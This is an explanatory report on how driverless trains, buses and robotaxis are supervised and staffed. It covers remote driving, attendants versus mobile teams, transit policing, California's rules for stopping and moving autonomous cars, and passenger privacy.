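If a failed train can still move, a remote driver could bring it to a station without staff having to walk to it. At 40 km/h, the train would cover the last 2 km in three minutes, while an employee would need 24 minutes just to reach the train on foot.

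Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, has been studying how remote driving could work on main lines. Its *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2023) describes 47 situations, mainly for freight trains. In many of them, a remote driver takes over because the automation has failed and the train would otherwise block the line.

Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, propose that operators introduce remote driving first in depots, then on empty main-line trains, and last on trains carrying passengers. When remote driving is the fallback for an automatic train without passengers, the remote driver might only need to bring it to the nearest station or depot, where local staff could take over.

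In Dutch trials with empty passenger trains, results for the cameras and communication delays looked promising. But the trains still needed a driver on board, partly because safety calls from dispatchers did not reach the remote driver's desk, so the trials needed more people than ordinary driving. Funke and colleagues say that someone able to act must answer every such call, but they list the technical solution as an open problem. Trials at a tram depot in Oslo went further, and staff there started, drove and braked trams remotely.

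The connection can also be lost, in which case Funke and colleagues want the train to apply its emergency brake automatically. This would prevent it from running on without a driver, but could strand passengers a second time.

Remote drivers also miss some of what they would notice in a cab. In the Berlin simulator study by Cogan and Milius, train drivers were more sceptical of the system than signallers and students. The 40 km/h speed came from a German rule for driving on sight after a disruption. The study left out incidents that put passengers in immediate danger, so it offers little evidence of how a remote driver would cope with a fire or a crowded, overheating train.

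Remote driving also depends on equipment that may itself have failed. It might have helped in Vancouver on 17 July 2014, when the trains still had power at first, but not four days later, when the control room had lost its communications. It could not have moved the train in Montreal that had no power. Operators would still need staff who can reach a train, even if remote driving greatly reduced how often those staff had to go out.

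### When a stopped car blocks the street

A stranded metro train mainly harms the people inside it. It blocks its own line, but signalling normally keeps other trains at a distance. Passengers in a stopped driverless taxi can usually get out and walk away, while everyone behind it has to find a way around. A minimal risk condition, the stop that an automated car makes when it cannot continue safely, may therefore reduce the risk of a crash but create a different danger for other people.

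Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected publicly reported examples:

- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten driverless taxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic.
- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution, but stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
- In Austin in 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved it.

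The cars in the Austin storm needed a better place to stop. They did what their designers intended, so more reliable software would not necessarily have helped. When a passenger sounds an alarm in a tunnel, metro designers have the train keep moving to a station if possible. A car that can still drive safely could likewise continue to a side street or car park, and a company could take its fleet off the road before a storm arrives.

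These examples show the kinds of harm a stopped car can cause, but not how often they happen. Tandon and colleagues drew on news reports, hearings and public records, and did not compare the incidents with the number of trips. Some of their cases also have little to do with a minimal risk condition. One involves a delivery robot in the way of a fire engine, and another a car that police pulled over for driving at night without headlights.

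Tandon and colleagues recommend building cars that understand police officers' gestures and spoken instructions and can accept guidance from remote staff. This would help a working car that does not know where to go, as long as it could tell an officer from a passer-by. If the car had broken down, or if remote staff were too busy to answer, as they were in the San Francisco power cut, an emergency crew would still have to move it by hand. San Francisco's transport agency has complained that taking manual control of these cars can be complicated.

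## Which staff remain on trains and in stations, and how many?

The passengers stranded in Vancouver and Montreal had to wait for staff to reach them. An employee already on the train could have explained what was happening and helped them get off sooner. Some metros keep an employee on every train, even though the trains can run without one.

This is called Attended GoA4. A benchmarking group of the world's metros coined the name because the railway standards did not allow for this arrangement. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* explains that the standards assume any employee on board has a job the train depends on. Trains in Attended GoA4 can run without the staff on board, so two lines with the same trains and signalling can have very different numbers of staff.

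### Why keep an attendant?

Some attendants are temporary. In 2016 the group studied good practice among 15 metros with experience of planning or running automated lines. After testing a new line, a metro may put staff on its trains to help passengers and respond quickly to problems while the service is unstable, then withdraw them once it stabilises.

Quick repair is a more lasting reason to keep staff. When someone pulls an emergency handle without good cause, the driver has to check the train and reset the handle, according to Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*. If the train is unattended, someone may have to travel to it first. Cohen, Barron and colleagues found in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (2015) that automated lines can run up to 42 trains an hour, or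 one every 86 seconds. At that frequency, a ten-minute wait for staff would hold up about seven trains behind the stopped one.

Some disabled passengers need help to board, particularly where the platform has a step or a wide gap. In a 2022 consultation response published by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), ASLEF, Britain's largest train drivers' union, asked for level boarding on all unattended trains because nobody on board could assist. Level boarding would let many wheelchair users travel without help, but a blind passenger whose train stops at the wrong station may still need a person.

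On lines without ticket gates, attendants can also check fares. Some posts remain because of labour agreements. An operator that wants a union to accept automation may promise to keep jobs by running more trains, or may share the savings by paying staff more for broader duties.

### Where to put the staff

Operators combine these arrangements in practice, but four basic models show the choices.

| Model | Example | Nearest help if a train stops in a tunnel | Extra on-board staff if the line runs more trains |
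|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant on every train | Docklands Light Railway | On the train | One for each train on duty |
| Roving stewards | Copenhagen | On some trains, otherwise on another train or at a station | Few or none |
| Staff in stations | Common among large metros | At a nearby station | None |
| Few visible staff | Stations that rely on machines and help points | A team that has to travel | None |

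**An attendant on every train** keeps help close, though the attendant may still have to get through a crowd. On Docklands trains, the attendant operates the doors and handles emergencies, according to *What is GoA?* (clondoner92, 2026), a blog post about London's trains. Docklands is a GoA3 operation, so a train cannot carry passengers without its attendant. If an attendant falls ill on an Attended GoA4 line, the operator could still run the train, provided its safety rules allow that.

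Guaranteeing an attendant on every train is expensive. If a line has 24 trains in service for 20 hours a day and each attendant spends 30 hours a week on the trains, the operator needs 112 attendants, before allowing for holidays and illness. Doubling the number of trains would raise that to 224.

**Roving stewards** cost much less. In Copenhagen, stewards move between trains and stations, helping passengers and checking tickets. With six stewards on duty at a time, the invented line would need only 28 employees, but at most a quarter of its trains would have a steward on board at any moment. This matters little if one train has a problem and can reach a station, because a steward can meet it there. If a power failure stops all 24 trains between stations, at least 18 would have no steward on board.

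**Station staff** are easier for passengers to find, and they can deal with platform doors and crowds as well as trains. Community of Metros' *Station Staffing Models* finds that metros most commonly staff their stations with multifunctional staff, specialists or both. More than half of the responding metros had changed their staffing models significantly in recent years.

Multifunctional staff might help passengers, check tickets and reset equipment in the same shift. Barcelona uses such staff on its automated Line 9. Community of Metros' *Knowledge Management* argues that combining tasks makes the work more varied and creates a career path for people who do not want to manage others. One metro recorded less absenteeism among its most multifunctional staff. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the metro may have given these jobs to its keenest employees. Multifunctional staff can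 still do only one task at a time, so a metro that merges three posts into one may have nobody on the platform during a repair.

Under a 2025 rule from China's Ministry of Transport, operators set staff posts according to each station's size, passenger numbers, equipment, degree of automation and emergency needs, among other factors. China does not prescribe one number for every station. A busy interchange may need people to manage crowds even if every train and ticket machine is automatic.

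**Stations with few visible staff** rely on machines, help points and employees who come when needed. Community of Metros' *Customer Assistance in Low Staff Environment*, a study of 31 metros, links the trend towards such stations mainly to staff shortages and changes in how passengers behave. Financial pressure and reduced face-to-face contact during the Covid-19 pandemic also encouraged metros to use self-service tools. These causes have little to do with driverless trains, and a metro can have many or few station staff whether or not its trains have drivers.

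### Fewer staff per train, or fewer staff?

Cohen and colleagues produced the most widely quoted staffing figures, using questionnaires and interviews with members of the benchmarking group. They concluded from data on 23 lines that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%.

Much of this wide range seems to depend on the stations. According to SkyriseCities (2020), a website about urban development, the study found that unattended systems had 70% fewer staff per train or station than fully staffed ones, but only 30% fewer where the stations had staff and the trains did not. More than half of the largest saving therefore appears to come from taking people out of stations, which does not require a driverless train. This estimate is rough because the lines may also differ in other ways. But a city that wants staffed platforms should plan for a reduction closer to 30% than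 to the headline figure of "70% savings in staff" in METRO Magazine's *The case for driverless trains by the numbers* (2015).

Dividing the number of staff by the number of trains and stations allows a fair comparison between short and long lines, but this ratio can fall even as the workforce grows. Suppose a line has 20 stations, 20 trains in service and 400 operational staff, or ten employees for each train or station. Automation reduces the ratio by 30%, to seven, and the operator then doubles the service to 40 trains. With 60 trains and stations, the line now employs 420 people, 20 more than before.

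This line gets twice as many trains with 5% more staff, which is a large gain in productivity. In practice, an extra unattended train would probably add fewer than seven jobs, so the workforce might still shrink. Whether it does depends on how much service the operator adds.

Thales, which was selling automation to metros, wrote that GoA4 makes new services affordable because the additional labour costs are "potentially zero". This is roughly true of driving, but extra trains still need cleaning and maintenance. Under Attended GoA4, each extra train also needs another attendant, so the operator has much less freedom to add trains cheaply at night or when a concert ends.

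Cohen and colleagues noted that some of the wage saving from having fewer staff depends on whether staff on automated lines earn more. If an operator has 30% fewer employees but pays each of them 20% more, its wage bill falls by only 16%.

Seven metros reported higher capital costs for lines capable of unattended operation, and two estimated the annual return on the investment at 10% to 15%. Two estimates are too few to establish the return another city should expect, especially one converting an old line.

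These figures are more than ten years old, and the automated network has since grown several times over. A later study by the benchmarking group drew on an expert workshop held in March 2025 in Madrid, where Metro de Madrid is converting Line 6. The study covers staffing, emergency management, platform doors and other equipment, but the group's public summary gives no staff totals. The 2015 range is still the best published starting point, but it is a poor basis for a budget.

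### What happened to the drivers in Paris

SkyriseCities reports that automation in Paris cut operating costs by about 30% compared with conventional service, though it does not break the figure down. When the operator, RATP, converted Line 1, it moved the drivers to other lines or into other jobs instead of dismissing them, so savings on one line may take years to reach the whole network.

Line 1 then needed fewer people, but RATP still had to pay those who had moved. It could save money as drivers elsewhere retired and it recruited fewer replacements. A metro with only one line can't move drivers to other lines, so it must retrain them as stewards, controllers or maintenance staff, or let them go. Shinde and Marinov, who forecast how automation might proceed on the West Midlands Metro in England, favour starting with partial automation, partly because it leaves time to move drivers into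 other jobs.

Automation can also move work elsewhere. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) found that remote driving of main-line trains did not always produce the expected benefits, because it sometimes required more staff or investment in the track. A fair count of jobs before and after automation therefore has to include the control room, the recovery teams and any contractors. An operator that counts only its own employees on the line can seem to save labour by paying another company to do the work.

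### Do passengers want someone on board?

In a survey of 519 people in 23 European countries, Europe's Rail described the grades of train automation and asked which one people would find most acceptable for their own travel.

| Grade | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| GoA1, a driver controls the train | 10% |
| GoA2, a driver supervises automatic driving | 36% |
| GoA3, no driver but staff on board | 47% |
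| GoA4, no staff on board | 7% |

When the researchers asked who should drive, however, 53% had no preference between a person and an automatic system, 35% preferred a person, and 12% preferred automation. Together, the answers suggest that many people do not mind a computer driving the train as long as an employee is on it.

The survey report overstates its finding when it says that only 7% "accepted" fully unattended trains, because respondents had to choose their favourite grade. Someone who prefers GoA3 may still be quite willing to board a GoA4 train. Average willingness to accept remote alternatives to staff was moderate, at 3.5 out of 5. Respondents rated the importance of having staff on board at 3.8 and their worry about cyberattacks at 3.6, although the report calls cybersecurity the predominant concern.

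The sample was also unusual. About a third of the original responses came from volunteers recruited through social media, and the rest from a paid panel. Almost half the participants lived in southern Europe, and 30% worked in the rail industry or had family or friends who did. The results are useful for identifying what worries people, but should not be taken as representative of European passengers as a whole.

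Earlier studies that Europe's Rail reviewed had similar findings. In a 2022 survey by Cogan and colleagues, 53% preferred GoA3 and 13% preferred GoA4. In interviews by Lemonnier and colleagues in 2023, participants widely accepted GoA3 but rejected GoA4. Participants in these and other studies feared coping alone with an assault or an illness, and did not trust remote staff to help. In a study of Sydney's trains, 60% wanted to keep a visible driver's cab on a train that did not need one.

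Using driverless transport seems to make people more willing to accept it. In a survey by Pakusch and Bossauer, 78% of all respondents accepted autonomous public transport, compared with 88% of those who had already used some form of it. People who like automation may be more likely to try it, so experience may not explain the whole difference. UITP, which represents operators, says passengers' reluctance is more a matter of perception than reality, because people around the world already use driverless metros.

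People do ride unattended trains, but ridership is an imperfect measure of comfort. A commuter may take one every day because it is the quickest way to work and still feel uneasy on it late at night. A metro could learn more by putting attendants on some evening trains and not others, then comparing passenger numbers, complaints and how safe people say they feel. Attendants might be worth their cost after dark but not during the morning rush, when the trains are full.

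### The union's case and the operators' case

ASLEF, the drivers' union, argues that an employee on the train can react to an emergency immediately. The union said the regulator's draft left it unclear how staff would reach or move unattended trains in tunnels, where they will often run. It also feared that controllers would be under too much pressure if they had to respond to incidents, drive trains remotely and assess faults on the network. In the same consultation, a reviewer from the British rail safety body RSSB said that without someone to reassure them, passengers might panic and leave the train by themselves.

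Operators and suppliers argue that staff should not be tied to trains that rarely need them. A mobile team can help at a busy station in the morning, check fares at midday and meet a faulty train in the evening. Trains can also keep running when staff are short. Thales cited the pandemic, which showed how hard it is to adapt a metro that needs a crew for every train. Cohen and colleagues also described unattended operation as more flexible and reliable, though they had only limited data on reliability.

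The union is right about long stops between stations. In Vancouver, attendants could have talked to passengers before people lost patience and walked out, and any attendants who could drive would already have been on board when the trains had to be driven manually. Controllers would also have had less work, because attendants could have told them which doors were open.

The union's argument supports having a trained person on the train, but that person need not be a driver in the cab. Docklands attendants meet most of the union's concerns without driving in normal service. Mobile staff may handle a short incident just as well as an onboard attendant. If a passenger collapses two minutes before the next station, an attendant at the other end of a crowded train might not reach them any sooner than an employee waiting on the platform.

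The choice then depends partly on cost. On the hypothetical line with 24 trains, putting an attendant on every train required 84 more employees than using roving stewards. At €50,000 each, they would cost €4.2 million a year. Vancouver's 20-minute response target had an estimated cost of 1 million Canadian dollars a year. The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but a metro that mainly wants faster rescues should consider mobile teams first. The case for attendants is stronger if they also help passengers, check fares and make people feel safe every day.

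Operators can rely on mobile teams only if the teams arrive on time. An operator could test this by stopping an empty train at an inconvenient place without warning the teams, then publish how long they took to reach it. If they regularly take longer than Vancouver's 20 minutes, passengers are not getting the protection the operator promised under the cheaper model.

### A death at the platform doors in Shanghai

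Staff who are close by may still fail to rescue a passenger. On 22 January 2022, at about 16:30, a platform door caught an elderly woman as she was getting off a train at Qi'an Road station in Shanghai, and she later died. The station is on Line 15, a GoA4 line that had opened a year earlier (Railway Gazette, 2021).

In *Shanghai metro passenger dies after being caught in platform screen door* (Global Times, 2022), the operator said staff rushed to help the passenger and immediately got her out. In *Woman dies after incident at Shanghai metro* (Zhou, 2022), the operator said it was still investigating the cause. These reports establish that staff were present and tried to free her, but they do not explain what the staff did to the door or whether the train moved while she was caught.

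Other accounts are more specific but less reliable. Neuvition's *How to Prevent the Subway Platform Screen Door Accidents?* (2022), a blog post from a company that sells sensors, says the train departed while staff were still trying to free her. The encyclopedia article *Qi'an Road* adds that staff had taken the door out of the detection system. If so, their attempt to help removed the protection that should have kept the train from leaving, but this is not established because no investigation report supports it.

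Shanghai Municipal Transportation Commission's *2022年度上海市城市轨道交通服务质量评价结果*, which covers the year to September 2022, ranked Line 15 among the bottom three of the city's 20 lines for service quality. It also called for better handling of sudden incidents across the metro. Line 15's low ranking may have had other causes, since the review also covered passenger satisfaction and general performance.

The death does not settle the argument about on-board staff, because an attendant might have seen the passenger and held the train, or might have been several carriages away. The less reliable accounts point to a danger that any metro can check for. An employee trying to free someone needs a simple way to keep the train still, and bypassing a door should never help clear the train to leave while a person is in the gap. Staff also need to practise freeing a trapped passenger, because they will have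 only seconds to choose the right control.

### Buses and taxis

An attendant costs much more per passenger on a small vehicle. If the attendant costs €30 an hour, each passenger's share is 10 cents an hour on a train carrying 300 people, €2.50 on a full 12-seat bus and €30 in a taxi with one passenger. Metro operators can therefore consider keeping someone on board, but a taxi company that did so would lose most of the saving from removing the driver.

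Besides driving, bus drivers help elderly and disabled passengers, deal with unpredictable behaviour, and notice dangers before they become obvious, according to *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, a 2022 policy brief from Carnegie Mellon University by Martelaro, Fox and colleagues. Buses in the United States must meet disability law, but in 2022 the industry had no standards for ramps and wheelchair restraints that work without a driver. In a survey the brief cites, respondents thought automated buses could be safer on the road but felt less safe inside them.

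Martelaro and colleagues concluded that buses would very probably still need skilled people on board. Tampere's small buses have since started running without onboard staff, while Stavanger's larger bus keeps an attendant. Their prediction therefore looks too broad to cover small shuttles, but it may hold for full-size buses, where more passengers need help and can share the cost of an attendant.

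The brief also shows that an on-board person can make things worse or be unable to prevent a crash. During the Tokyo Games in 2021, an automated shuttle hit a blind Paralympic athlete after its operator overrode the system, wrongly assuming that the athlete could see the vehicle and would not cross. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck reversed into a shuttle that had already stopped. The attendant pressed the emergency button but did not have time to switch to manual control and move the shuttle. Martelaro and colleagues want safety regulators to compare the hazards with and without a trained operator, and to involve frontline workers and their unions.

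Driverless taxi companies have divided the driver's job among several people and machines. *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) traces who or what now does each part, based on interviews with 13 experts, 11 rides in driverless taxis and earlier studies of drivers' work.

| Driver's task | Who does it in a driverless taxi service |
|---|---|
| Cleaning and refuelling | Service technician |
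| Answering riders' questions | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with incidents and emergency crews | Field support agent who travels to the car |
| Collecting the fare | App |
| Helping disabled riders and calming conflicts | Nobody |

The empty post in the last row involves the same kind of work that keeps attendants on metro trains. Companies are trying to fill it with automatic ramps, wheelchair restraints and separate compartments, but one expert told the researchers that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part". But Kaplan and colleagues cite a pilot in which some women preferred a car without a driver because taxi drivers had assaulted them. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found that low cost, recommendations and curiosity led most people to try the service, so early riders may not be representative of people who need assistance.

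Remote staff can provide some reassurance. KrASIA reports that first-time riders leaving concerts in Guangzhou in 2026 pressed the help button in Pony.ai's taxis to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change their destination. Remote staff can answer such questions but cannot lift a suitcase or fold a wheelchair.

A later study, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), found that automation had changed jobs throughout the taxi service, not only the driver's. Companies spread some tasks across several roles, combined others and created new supporting work. It is therefore misleading to estimate job losses by counting drivers alone, or to count every new post as a replacement. Trustworthy AI at GW's *Systems Engineering Team Reveals How Automated Vehicles Are Transforming Labor* says the team found new mid-skill jobs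 but could not predict whether the total number of jobs would rise or fall.

Judging by industry figures, driverless cars will probably need fewer workers per car than ordinary taxis. Fortune (2026) reports that companies will need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 driverless vehicles they deploy each year. A thousand ordinary taxis need at least 1,000 drivers if all of them are on the road at once, and more if they run in shifts. The figure of 190 may leave out remote assistants, but it includes factory jobs that ordinary cars also need. Total employment could hold up only if cheaper rides led to far more trips, and the new jobs might be in different places and require skills the drivers don't have.

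## Who keeps order and deals with the police?

A driver or attendant helps keep order just by being there. Without one, someone else has to respond to an assault, remove a trespasser, or wake a passenger who has slept past the last stop. Driverless cars also make traffic law harder to enforce, because police enforce it mainly by stopping drivers and talking to them.

### Security on an unattended train

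Operators combine equipment with people, and each covers for some weaknesses of the others.

| Means | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Show staff what is happening, deter some offenders and record evidence | Useful during an incident only if someone is watching |
| Alarms and intercoms | Connect a passenger to a controller, who can also speak to the carriage | The attacker may notice the call |
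| Text messages to police | Let a passenger report a problem discreetly | Too slow for an emergency |
| Attendants and security patrols | Calm a dispute, give first aid, check for people left on board | Cannot be on every train |
| Police | Use force and make arrests | Usually have to travel to the incident |

A controller using cameras and an intercom can send help but can't physically intervene. Suppose one passenger attacks another just after an unattended train leaves a station, and the next stop is two minutes away. The victim presses the alarm, and the train continues to the station. The controller can warn the attacker that cameras are recording and that police are on their way. But the victim is still shut in a carriage with the attacker for two minutes, or longer if nobody is waiting at the station to help.

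Vandalism is less urgent, and recordings may help police identify the culprit later. Before a train goes to the depot, a controller can check its cameras for people left on board. But a camera may miss someone lying between the seats, so it is safer for an employee to walk through the train.

### Vancouver's transit police

SkyTrain has never had drivers, and since December 2005 Vancouver has had a police force just for public transport, the first in Canada. The force started with 75 officers and by 2025 had 204, along with 24 community safety officers and 106 civilian staff, according to Metro Vancouver Transit Police's *2025 Report to the Community* (2026). It spent 64.6 million Canadian dollars that year.

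If each officer works about 1,700 hours a year, then on average about 40 are on duty at a time. SkyTrain alone has more than 50 stations, and the force also polices buses. Even if no officer did detective or office work, most stations would have no police officer at a given moment.

Other staff fill some of the gaps. TransLink's *Transit Security* lists 57 full-time security officers, who can also penalise people for not paying fares. TransLink trains SkyTrain attendants in first aid and emergency response, and its cameras cover all areas of its stations. Passengers have emergency telephones and buttons that stop the trains.

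These staff cannot safely handle every incident. In Mass Transit's *Metro Vancouver Transit Police and police partners ramping up patrols*, Tony Rebelo, whose union represents 1,000 SkyTrain employees, said they lacked the training and tools to "deal with violent offenders". Police need special preparation to deal with trespassers on the track, since a mistake could injure someone or stop trains for thousands of passengers. The Metro Vancouver Transit Police trained its officers in new procedures for these incidents in late 2024, the force told its board in *Board Report No. 2025 12* (2025).

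The annual report includes these figures for the whole transport network:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger boardings | 404.2 million | 396.3 million |
| Crimes against people | 1,458 | 1,428 |
| Crimes against people per 100,000 boardings | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Crimes against property | 1,508 | 1,454 |
| Crimes against property per 100,000 boardings | 0.373 | 0.367 |
| Reported sex offences | 164 | 138 |

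That is about one reported crime against a person for every 278,000 boardings. The risk on each trip is low, although victims do not report every crime. The figures combine SkyTrain with buses and other services, so they cannot show how safe the driverless trains are by themselves.

Police mostly learn about incidents from other people. In 2023, only 16% of Metro Vancouver Transit Police's calls for service arose because officers saw an incident or were already there, according to the force's *2023 Year End Strategic Plan Report* (2024). Passengers can text its dispatchers at any hour about problems that don't need an emergency response (*Text 87-77-77*). In 2024, the force had 6,503 text conversations and opened 2,103 files from text messages.

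The annual report does not include response times, the information a passenger on an unattended train most needs. The force could publish the time between a passenger's alarm and the arrival of someone who can help, with separate figures for late evenings and outlying stations.

### Does visible staff reduce crime or fear?

Less crime does not necessarily make passengers feel safer. In Vancouver, perceived safety fell by 2.1% in 2024, the fourth annual decline in a row, according to Metro Vancouver Transit Police's *2024 Year End Strategic Plan Report* (2025). Yet reported crime fell that year, and community safety officers and transit security increased their patrols. Passengers may be reacting to news of a few serious attacks, or to shouting and drug use that never appear in the crime figures. They might also have felt even less safe without the extra patrols.

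Two other North American transport systems reported less crime after police became more visible. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, doubled its police presence and put more officers on trains, according to Mass Transit's *Crime on BART sees major drop as ridership surges*. But BART had also installed 715 taller fare gates by August 2025, which may have kept some offenders out, so the overall drop doesn't show how much the officers contributed.

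Winnipeg police ran a 15-week campaign of visible patrols and targeted enforcement, mainly on buses, from September to December 2025. They recorded fewer crimes and fewer calls for service, according to NetNewsLedger's *Winnipeg police say a focused transit safety strategy*. The police were assessing their own campaign, and crime may vary with the season. A better test would assign patrols to randomly chosen routes and compare those routes with the rest over the same weeks.

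None of these comparisons isolates the effect of removing the driver. BART still has train operators, Winnipeg's buses have drivers, and SkyTrain has no earlier period with drivers to compare. A metro driver spends most of the trip in a cab, so removing the driver may matter less for security than removing staff from the carriages or stations. In several of the surveys on automation, passengers feared facing an assault alone. That fear is a good reason to test on-board patrols, but it is not evidence that driverless trains have more crime.

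A metro converting an old line to driverless operation could study this directly by recording crime and passengers' sense of safety before and after the conversion, both on that line and on a similar one that keeps its drivers. It would need to keep station staffing and patrols the same during the study. New platform doors and trains could still affect the results.

### How police stop a car with no driver

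In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to ticket, so they contacted the company instead, according to AP's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a **notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance**, which goes to the company responsible for the car. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, sets out most of the procedure. A stop could go like this:

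1. The car detects the police signal and pulls over.
2. The officer follows the company's instructions for approaching the car and making sure that it will not drive off.
3. The officer may tell a remote worker that a notice will follow.
4. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene.
5. The company sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

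An officer cannot question a driver about a turn the software made, but California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation behind the notices, allows the department to request audio and video of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. These records could be better evidence than a driver's memory, especially if the same fault affects other cars.

The notice has no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A human driver who breaks the same law can expect a fine and may lose their licence after several violations. Driverless taxis do get parking fines, so a company can pay more for parking badly than for an illegal turn. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to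 Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

But fines may not influence a large company much. The parking tickets came to nearly $1 million, and Waymo still got them at a faster rate in 2026 than in 2025, though it was also running more taxis. Notices could have more effect if the DMV used them to find repeated faults and restricted the company's permit until the company fixed those faults.

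For that to work, the DMV has to receive the notices. When police issue one without stopping the car, the regulation requires them to send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, they only have to leave the notice in the car or give it to the company. A company that fails to pass it on risks its permit, but the DMV might never learn of the notice. Requiring police to send a copy every time would fix this with little extra work.

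### Getting cars out of the way

A notice of a past offence does not help an officer who needs a car to move now. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic while a crew cleared debris. A driverless Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars until officers closed it, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited this incident and one other when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

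Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its taxis for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Human drivers understand that an officer's raised hand overrides a green light. If a driverless car misses the gesture, police need another way to give it instructions.

California's regulation requires companies to have a telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link at the car. A remote worker who understands the car's situation must answer calls on either one within 30 seconds. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These requirements took effect on 1 July 2026.

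The 30-second limit addresses the long hotline calls during San Francisco's power cut, but it covers only the time until someone answers and sets no deadline for moving the car out of the way.

Emergency officials can also order a whole fleet out of an area, using what the regulation calls an emergency geofencing message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter while the order lasts. The company has two minutes to send the order to its cars, but the cars may take longer to leave.

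For example, a car 500 metres from the edge of the area needs about 75 seconds to drive out at 15 mph. If the company uses its full two minutes, the car leaves more than three minutes after the official's message, even on an empty road. Traffic or a blocked street could hold it there much longer. A city that waits until a major fire to prepare may be unable to send these messages in time, because a company has up to 30 business days to give officials what they need to start sending them.

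California will collect some evidence on whether cars still get stuck. Companies must report how long a car stood in a traffic lane before a person drove or retrieved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But they do not have to report a car that eventually drives away by itself, however long it stood there. The reports could therefore miss most of the delays that slow remote assistance causes.

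Texas also tightened its rules after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. It now requires licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Officials can check whether companies meet California's time limits by calling the hotline or running a drill. Written plans need similar tests, because a plan that looks thorough may still fail on a busy night.

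### Who is watching the passengers?

Remote staff can use the same equipment to protect passengers and to watch them. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) adds that the car waited in a parking lot until San Mateo police arrived.

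The privacy objection is that passengers may be watched or listened to throughout a trip without knowing by whom, or what would make the company call the police. An ordinary taxi driver can also overhear a conversation and report a crime, but does not keep a recording that others can copy and search years later. A driverless taxi company can also link a recording to the passenger's account, pick-up point and destination, which makes it more revealing than pictures of strangers in a metro carriage.

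Operators can reply that they are responsible for a car with no employee inside, and that cameras may be the only way to notice a weapon or an unconscious passenger. In a September 2026 case that supports their argument, San Francisco police stopped a Waymo taxi after an alert from the car and arrested two juveniles with a loaded rifle, according to *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026).

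The rifle case justifies acting on an immediate danger, but not keeping every recording or listening to every conversation. A company could switch on microphones only when a passenger calls or an alarm sounds, show a light whenever a remote worker is watching or listening, and delete recordings of uneventful trips soon afterward. It could also require a court order before giving police stored recordings, unless someone is in immediate danger.

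California's regulation gives companies a choice about personal information that the driving system collects but does not need for safe operation. They must either tell passengers in writing what they collect and how they use it, or make the information anonymous. A taxi company that chooses disclosure does not need passengers' consent, so someone who objects may only be able to decline the ride. The rule also depends on what counts as "necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle". Footage used to detect an unfastened seat belt probably qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a recording of teenagers drinking does.

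People outside the car have even less choice, because its cameras film them as it drives past. A company that relies on disclosure has to inform only its passengers, not the pedestrians it records.

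## What does the law require, and who is responsible?

Lawmakers can regulate the supervision of driverless vehicles in two ways. They can set staffing rules, such as how many people a company must have on duty, what licences they need and where they work. Or they can set required results, such as how safe the service must be or how fast someone must answer a call, and let the company decide how to achieve them.

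An inspector can check a staffing rule by counting the people in a control room, but checking a rule about results takes evidence that is mostly held by the company. Many laws combine the two kinds of rule. China's trial rules for automated metros rely mainly on staffing and require a driver in the cab of every passenger train, while Britain's rules focus more on results.

### Britain's test for unattended trains

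In its principles for unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road expects the automatic system as a whole to achieve an outcome at least as good as a railway with human drivers and controllers. It also expects any equipment that takes over a person's job to do that job at least as safely as the person did.

The second part makes the test much stricter because it judges each function separately. Platform doors might save more lives than drivers did, so a line judged only on total deaths could pass easily even if passengers in a stopped train were worse off than before. Under the second part, the operator would have to improve its evacuations too.

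The principles are guidance, but railway safety regulations from 2006 require the risk assessment behind them. The operator has to consider how far each basic function of running a train depends on a driver, an attendant or the system alone.

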